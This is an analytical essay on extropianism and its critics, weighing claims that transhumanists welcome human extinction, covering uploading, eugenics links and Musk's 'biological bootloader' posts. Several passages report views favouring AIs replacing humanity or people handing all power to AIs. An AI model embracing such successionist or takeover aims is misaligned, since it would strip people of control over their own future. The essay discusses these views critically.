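Dale Carrico, a long-standing critic of transhumanism, thought people exaggerated the movement's importance. In *the funhouse mirror has two faces* (2013), he answered a writer who described transhumanism as snowballing into an international movement. Carrico called it a "minute, marginal, minority subculture or fandom", no bigger than it had been twenty or forty years before, and named the Extropy Institute as one of its possible starting points. He was right that the movement was small, given how few members the Institute had. But a small group can have a large effect if a few future founders and investors listen to it, and Altman's remark suggests that some did.

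Torres also treats the seven movements as nearly one. In the Truthdig article, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, on which accelerationism and effective altruism are an inch apart and research on AI's present harms is three feet away. The writer Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk that Torres mistakes shared assumptions for shared conclusions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence can and should spread to the stars, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. That similarity is real, but it doesn't help predict how either party votes.

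### Becker's complaint

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but for a different reason. He worries that billionaires use fantasies about the future to justify their power today. In his view, superintelligence is imaginary and people won't settle other planets. He writes that most of our greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that more technology is unlikely to solve them.

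The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) finds this incoherent. In *The penalty of Adams*, a very hostile review, he objects that Becker can't call superintelligence impossible and also demand heavy regulation to prevent it. That would be a contradiction if preventing superintelligence were the only purpose of regulation. But a company can take people's data, money and electricity while pursuing something it will never achieve, so Becker can consistently want to restrain it.

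David Wood, the futurist who pressed More about the risks of AI, gives a more useful assessment in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025). He agrees with Becker that technology leaders overrate their judgement outside their own fields, are naive about space colonies, and override their critics out of moral certainty. But he rejects Becker's argument that superintelligence would require completely understanding and copying the human brain. Neural networks learn their abilities, so their makers don't need to understand the brain first. Wood's objection is sound, and it matters here because if Becker's reassurance were right and nobody could build a machine that surpasses us, Torres would not need to fear that such a machine will replace us.

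### Does becoming posthuman mean dying out?

Torres describes two ways in which a digital successor could replace our species. People might upload themselves and abandon biology, or they might build independent AIs that take over. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Torres discusses at length, wants neither. When asked in 2025 whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated, then said yes and added that he wanted people to transform their bodies and minds. He said he would rather keep his body than have a computer program that simulates him.

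Torres argues against uploading by quoting the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls it an expensive and "technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. Torres adds that a self, unlike a program, can't be copied, because if one copy of you were in France and another in China, you would be in two places at once. This shows that two copies can't both be identical to you, as Parfit recognised, but it doesn't show that a single upload would be somebody else. Similarly, an amoeba's ability to split in two doesn't stop it from being the same amoeba from one day to the next before it splits.

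Whether uploading kills people depends on which theory of personal identity is correct, and More and the animalists disagree about that. If Pigliucci is right and everybody chose to upload, everybody would die by mistake. More would hate that outcome as much as Torres would. They disagree about whether uploading is safe because they disagree about what a person is.

Even if uploading preserves people, Torres can still call the result human extinction, because no members of *Homo sapiens* would be left. The word "extinction" covers three separate things.

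In his own writings, More's ideal is voluntary change. His 1999 "Letter to Mother Nature" (reprinted in full in Wood (2018), *Transhumanism freed from the fantasies*) thanks nature for our brains, complains about ageing and poor impulse control, and announces seven amendments to the human constitution. In the first, people will each decide how long to live, and in the last, they refuse to remain purely biological. More says that the amendments will make us transhuman "as individuals". These changes don't require anyone to die, and anyone can decline them.

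Such choices could make humanity gradually disappear without anyone intending it. If nine tenths of each generation became posthuman and the rest had only enough children to replace themselves, a human population of 8.3 billion would fall to less than one person after ten generations, or about 300 years. If half of each generation became posthuman, it would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years. But the outcome depends on the birth rate. Even if half of each generation left, the human population would hold steady if the remaining couples had four children each, and the people who refused to change might well be the ones who wanted large families.

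More seems comfortable with our biology mattering less and less. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, he expects our chromosomes to become "almost vestigial" to our identity. Torres is therefore right that More does not set out to preserve the species. A chapter on his Principles in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008) makes a similar point, that transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction". That is true, but a principle can permit an outcome without requiring it or making it likely. For example, the belief that couples should decide for themselves whether to have children is also consistent with human extinction.

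But neither More's letter nor his Principles recommends killing people. Critics sometimes infer that they do from his description of humanity as a temporary stage in evolution. Brady Stiller, whose 2025 review of More's early essay *Transhumanism* appears in *Words Worth Noting* (2026), took the phrase as proof that transhumanists are loyal to their philosophy and not to "our shared humanity". A stage can end without anyone dying, though, as childhood does. The phrase is sinister only if the next stage begins with other beings instead of us.

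Torres (2026) uses the word "extinction" broadly enough to blur these differences. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* calls both Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander "pro-extinctionist". Alexander hopes that scientists will have the time and resources to make superintelligence safe, and Torres grants that in his vision it would transform those who want to be transformed. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop anyone from building a machine that would kill us. One can object to their long-term hopes, but the label doesn't help much in telling who is dangerous if it applies equally to them and to someone who would let machines exterminate us.

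### Bacteria and chimpanzees

Ćirković replies that new forms of life don't require old ones to die out. Bacteria found more places to live after complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He adds that most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humanity neither necessary nor desirable.

The examples show that extinction need not follow, but they offer limited comfort. Bacteria do well partly because they can live where larger creatures can't, including inside them. Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, died out. A machine that needed land, electricity and metals would compete for resources our civilisation also uses.

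Ćirković also quotes Hanson, who wrote in 2023 that human-level AIs will be our descendants and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, however strange. This weakens Ćirković's case, because if we should side with AIs as our descendants, it is harder to explain why we should mind if they replace us. The appeal to evolution isn't persuasive either. Natural selection favours whatever spreads its own genes, and AIs carry none of ours. Even if it did favour siding with AIs, we could reasonably ignore that, as people already do when they use contraception.

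In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the other book that Ćirković reviews, the literary critic Adam Kirsch pairs transhumanists with environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people, because both groups imagine a world without humans. More places himself at the opposite extreme from these environmentalists. His September 2024 essay "The Voice of the Void", listed in *Extropic Thoughts*, is subtitled "The Far End of the Human-Hating Spectrum". In a comment recommending the essay, he called supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who want people to stop having children, "appalling", and said they were only the extreme end of a range that includes many environmentalists.

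More objects to that movement even though it proposes that we die out by choice, so his objection can't rest on his ban on coercion. He must think that something valuable would be lost. If that is human life, a gradual disappearance should trouble him too. If it is minds and their achievements, posthumans could make up for the loss. Kirsch's comparison is wrong about More's motives, since a man who wants everyone to live for centuries doesn't hate people. But it does raise the question of whether humanity itself is worth preserving, which More's dislike of misanthropes doesn't answer.

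### Would extropians impose it on everyone else?

The Principles are the best evidence against the claim about consent, because Max More rejected coercion in every version. The most damning evidence for the claim comes from a few individuals. Yudkowsky, as a teenager on the mailing list, was prepared to accept everybody's death if a superintelligence judged it right, though most of those who replied objected.

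Moravec is harder to dismiss, because he was an established scientist and a keynote speaker at the Institute's first conference. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel quotes an interviewer who would not equate poor people with "failed reptilian strains", and Moravec's reply, "But I would." Goertzel saw a deep contradiction between this detachment and More's benevolence. He was right that the two conflict, and the Institute admired both men without resolving the contradiction.

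Wood objects to judging a whole movement by such remarks. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, he points out that some Christians deny evolution, but nobody should conclude that all do. He offers himself as a counterexample to the TESCREAL bundle because he is a transhumanist but not a longtermist ("I'm a T but not an L"). He wants technology to help people alive today and rejects the idea that vast numbers of future people can outweigh them. He also rejects successionism, which he defines as welcoming AI's displacement of humanity whatever happens to the humans.

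This is a good reply to anyone who infers each member's opinion from the acronym. It is a weaker defence of the movement, because a doctrine can make an ugly conclusion easy to reach even if most believers never reach it. Testing for this requires looking at what the doctrine forbids and how members respond when someone breaks its rules. Extropianism does fairly well on both counts.

The comparison with eugenics depends on the same distinction. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres as placing these movements in a second wave of eugenics, which relies on new technology, whereas the first relied on controlling who had children. There are real connections. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023, Bostrom apologised for an old racist email about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians list. These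 facts are good evidence about attitudes among some of the people involved, but they don't refute what Bostrom says about AI. Wood complains that Becker implies they do.

People condemn the old eugenics above all because states sterilised citizens against their will, and More would have opposed that as firmly as Torres does. Yet in his letter to Mother Nature he carelessly writes that "we" will fix "all individual and species defects", though the species includes people who don't think they are defective. He probably meant only people who want the changes, since elsewhere in the letter he writes of changes that people "as individuals" consider healthy, but "we" can easily shift from meaning willing volunteers to meaning everyone.

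James Hughes, a critic within the movement, worried about coercion that appears benevolent. He had earlier quarrelled with the Extropy Institute over economics, accusing its American members of "anarcho-capitalist orthodoxy". After Hughes corrected several errors in his essay, More complained in January 2002 that it was still slanted. In 2010 Hughes raised a more serious problem, in a passage quoted in *Critique of transhumanism* (2010). He wrote that even staunchly libertarian transhumanists seemed unaware that arguments for government by benign superintelligent beings who know our interests better than we do "recapitulate arguments for totalitarianism" from the French Revolution to Marxism-Leninism.

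Hughes's criticism is the most damaging of those considered here, because the outcome he describes could come about without anyone killing or hating people. Someone who would never let a committee of experts run the economy may still gladly let a machine run everything. More's reason for distrusting planners, that they can't gather all the scattered knowledge they need, might not apply to a superintelligence. An extropian who relies on that argument alone has no reason to refuse a clever enough planner, unlike one who thinks people should run their own lives even when somebody else could do it better.

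Torres made a related objection in October 2026. Torres writes that the AI Futures Project hopes for a future in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. But almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people, according to Torres, want to be ruled by machines, live as software or fill the galaxy with posthumans. Torres exaggerates the unanimity, since nobody has polled them all, but a large majority probably would refuse today. The usual answer is that they will change their minds once they understand the proposal, which assumes that people who disagree have not thought about it. Torres asks how the handover would happen if they did not change their minds, and suggests that it could lead to war. Supporters of a plan that depends on everybody's consent need to explain what they will do if people refuse.

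### Can More speak for transhumanism?

On 2 September 2025, Taibbi (2025) published *On the "Ersatz Religion" of Transhumanism*, an interview with another critic, the doctor Aaron Kheriaty, who thought the movement was a substitute religion in conflict with human nature. More responded the next day with "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", his most recent reply to critics. He wrote in the subtitle that both men "get it wrong".

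Torres also calls the movements a religion. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for purpose in improving this world, and that if working together for a better future makes a community religious, there is nothing wrong with such a religion. The conflict with human nature is real, since More gives human nature no authority, but someone can want to change human nature for the sake of the people who have it.

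More's replies settle what he believes, but not what transhumanism is. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* argues that transhumanism is prone to schism and that More's attempt to guard his own version of it is futile, because others, such as Bostrom, have more influence. But if More can't disown successionists on behalf of all transhumanists, Torres can't attribute their views to him either.

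### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces Elon Musk's use of the metaphor to 3 August 2014, when he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his earlier warning but still expressed concern about safety.

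The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That goes a little further than Musk did, because he didn't write that people should die or disappear. But the metaphor makes Marcus's conclusion easy to draw, and the post described as success what had been a fear in 2014.

Two weeks later Musk explained himself at more length to his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said AI might still threaten human survival and people could not expect to stay in control of minds far beyond their own. He hoped to give AI curiosity and a love of truth, so that it would value human civilisation as an interesting product of evolution. It might then treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance.

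Others go further. Torres reports that in June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" in a San Francisco mansion. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told *Vox* that he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out people. Lanier was giving his impression of people he knows, and neither report shows how common the view is or that anyone took it from the Extropians.

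Extropian premises provide part of the argument for replacing humanity. More held that a mind needn't be biological, that intelligence should spread beyond the Earth and that humanity is unfinished. But a successionist also needs to believe that nothing important is lost when better minds replace people who wanted to go on living. Extropians built their movement on denying this. They paid to be frozen because they thought that no successor, however brilliant, would make up for their own deaths.

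Musk's hope for a nature reserve is closer to the Institute's case for preserving wilderness, except that humans take the place of the wildlife. Like chimpanzees in a reserve, they might live quite well, but they would not decide its boundaries.
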